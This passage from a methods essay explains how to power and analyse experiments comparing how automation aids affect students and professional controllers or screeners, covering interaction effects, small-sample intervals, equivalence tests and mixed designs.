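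### The interaction and its cost

An unaided baseline lets the researcher calculate the interaction, which is how much more the aid changes one group's performance than the other's:

interaction = (professionals with aid − professionals without aid) − (students with aid − students without aid)

In the earlier invented example, automation raises students' misses from 30 to 50 and captains' from 10 to 30, so the interaction is (30 − 10) − (50 − 30) = 0.

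An interaction is hard to measure because it combines four averages, each with its own random error. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives its standard error, which is the typical size of that combined error. With *n* people in each of the four cells, and a standard deviation of σ between people in the same cell:

standard error = √(σ²/*n* + σ²/*n* + σ²/*n* + σ²/*n*) = 2σ/√*n*

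To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided 5% test, the true interaction must be about 2.8 standard errors. The smallest interaction that an experiment can reliably detect is therefore:

2.8 × 2σ/√*n* = 5.6σ/√*n*

With 15 people per cell, the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect between the aid's effects on students and on professionals is 5.6σ/√15, or about 1.45 standard deviations. If the aid didn't change the professionals' performance at all, it would have to move the average student past roughly 93% of the students without it. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations requires (5.6/0.5)², or about 126, people per cell, which is about 500 in total.

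Extra students can only partly make up for a shortage of professionals. With 15 professionals and 60 students per cell, the smallest detectable interaction is about 1.14 standard deviations. Even with unlimited students, it would be about 1.02, because the uncertainty about the professionals would remain.

Gelman's figure of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. For example, an aid might improve scores by 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, for a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. An experiment with 80% power to detect that main effect has only 10% power to detect the interaction. If the interaction is significant, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large. But if the aid helps one group by 40 points and the other not at all, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes no more people to detect. A small experiment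 could therefore reveal that experts are immune to an effect, but probably not that they are somewhat less susceptible.

Psychologists often run experiments that are too small to detect an interaction, such as an aid affecting students and professionals differently. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential journals and found a median power of 18% to detect an interaction of typical size. Researchers sometimes test each group separately instead, and conclude that the aid affects the groups differently if its effect is significant for students but not for professionals. The research-methods blog Data Colada calls this bad reasoning. Two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

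A mixed design, in which each person works both with and without the aid, needs fewer participants because differences in ability between people largely cancel out. The table compares the number of participants needed for 80% power, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores.

| Interaction to detect | Total people, if each works with or without the aid | Total people, if each does both |
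|---|---|---|
| 1.45 standard deviations | 60 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 128 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 504 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 1,396 | 350 |

The figures for the smallest groups are slightly optimistic, but a mixed design makes a study of professionals more feasible. Its main drawback is that the first session can influence the second. Someone who has just seen the aid fail may be more alert in the next session, and participants improve with practice. Half of each group should therefore start without the aid, and the researcher should check whether the order affected the results.

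### Counting a single failure

When an experiment includes only one automation failure, as Metzger and Parasuraman's did, each participant provides a single yes-or-no result. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. If eight of 16 controllers miss the failure, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 72%. Narrowing it to 40% to 60% would take more than 90 controllers.

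The difference between two groups is more uncertain than the rate in either group. If 12 of 16 students miss the failure, compared with half of the controllers, the observed difference is 25 percentage points. But the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52 points higher among students to 8 points higher among controllers.

Adding failures would give more data per person, although ten failures from one controller are less informative than one failure from each of ten controllers. Frequent failures would also make people more watchful. One compromise is to start with a single unexpected failure, introduce several more later, and analyse the first separately. The researcher can also record how often people check the raw data before anything goes wrong, which gives many observations without making anyone suspicious.

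### When the difference isn't significant

Small experiments often find no significant difference between students and professionals, but this doesn't show that the groups are alike. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that such a result only means that the data wouldn't be surprising if there were no difference. The same data may be just as unsurprising if there is a large difference. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this on a non-significant result.

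In Chavaillaz and colleagues' data, the aid lowered *c*, the measure of reluctance to report a weapon, by 0.33 among students and 0.26 among screeners. The difference of 0.07 was far from significant, but a rough 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.32, so the aid could have affected students much more than screeners, or somewhat less.

The same caution applies to the study by Cartocci and colleagues. Controllers had a lower mental workload and were more willing to use an AI tool when it displayed a heatmap of possible solutions. The researchers say this was true regardless of expertise. But even if all 21 participants used both versions of the tool, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in benefit between experts and students only if that difference was at least about 1.2 standard deviations of the individual changes. The heatmaps may have helped both groups, but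 the study is too small to show that they helped both equally.

A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that two groups are practically alike. She first decides how large a difference would matter, such as 0.5 standard deviations in either direction. She then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference below −0.5 and one to reject a difference above 0.5. If both are significant, she can conclude that the true difference is probably too small to matter. Both are significant when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

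Lakens gives a formula for comparing two averages. An interaction has twice the variance, so the formula becomes:

*n* per cell = 4(1.645 + 1.282)²/0.5² ≈ 137

That requires about 550 people in total for 80% power, if the aid affects both groups equally. With limits of 0.3 standard deviations, the total rises to about 1,500. A mixed design can reduce these numbers to about a quarter, under the same assumption as before.

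Choosing the limits is a practical judgment. When researchers have no better basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that they have enough participants to detect. This makes sense in basic research but is risky for a safety decision, because a small experiment would have wide limits, and researchers could conclude that two groups are equivalent despite a difference that matters. An engineer should instead base the limits on how many additional missed failures would change the design. If she only needs to rule out that the aid harms professionals more than students, a single one-sided test is enough, and with a limit of 0.5 standard deviations it requires about 400 people instead of 550.

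### Students first, then professionals

Few researchers can recruit hundreds of controllers, so it makes sense to use students for the questions they can answer. The first experiments, with students, can test whether the aid has an effect and which version works best. They can also show whether the instructions are clear, how much practice people need, and whether the planned failures are too easy or too hard to notice. Researchers can also use the correlation between students' scores with and without the aid to plan later experiments.

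Researchers shouldn't use students' results to predict how large the effect will be in professionals, because this works only if the effect is the same at every level of expertise. They also shouldn't always end the research if students show no effect, because a new display can disrupt old habits that professionals have and students don't.

A few professionals should therefore take part from the beginning. De Rooij's research on a future airspace, in which automation handles some flights and controllers handle the rest, shows how much they can contribute. In the first simulator experiment, professional controllers could choose which flights to hand over. They mostly ignored the suggestions on the screen, and most rejected the idea of giving the automation a separate geographical area. They preferred to divide flights by how much the flights interact with each other. Students could have tried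 the same display, but they would have had less basis for such objections.

De Rooij then studied simpler parts of the problem. In one experiment, controllers rated the complexity of a single flight added to real traffic. They disagreed about many flights but reliably identified the simplest and most complex ones. The last experiment returned to a realistic simulation, with more capable automation and two better-founded ways of dividing the flights. Controllers preferred the one based on interactions between flights, which was also slightly more efficient. All these experiments used professionals, but students could do some of the intermediate work in a similar programme if the ladder showed that they could learn the relevant steps.

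Once the design is settled, professionals should do a task close to their own work, both with and without the aid. If the purpose is to decide whether to install the aid, the researcher can spend her whole budget on estimating its effect on professionals precisely. She needs to include students only if she also wants to know whether the two groups differ. Both groups should then do the same task, and she should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the effect is much smaller in professionals, she can test trainees at several stages of training to find out when it starts to shrink.
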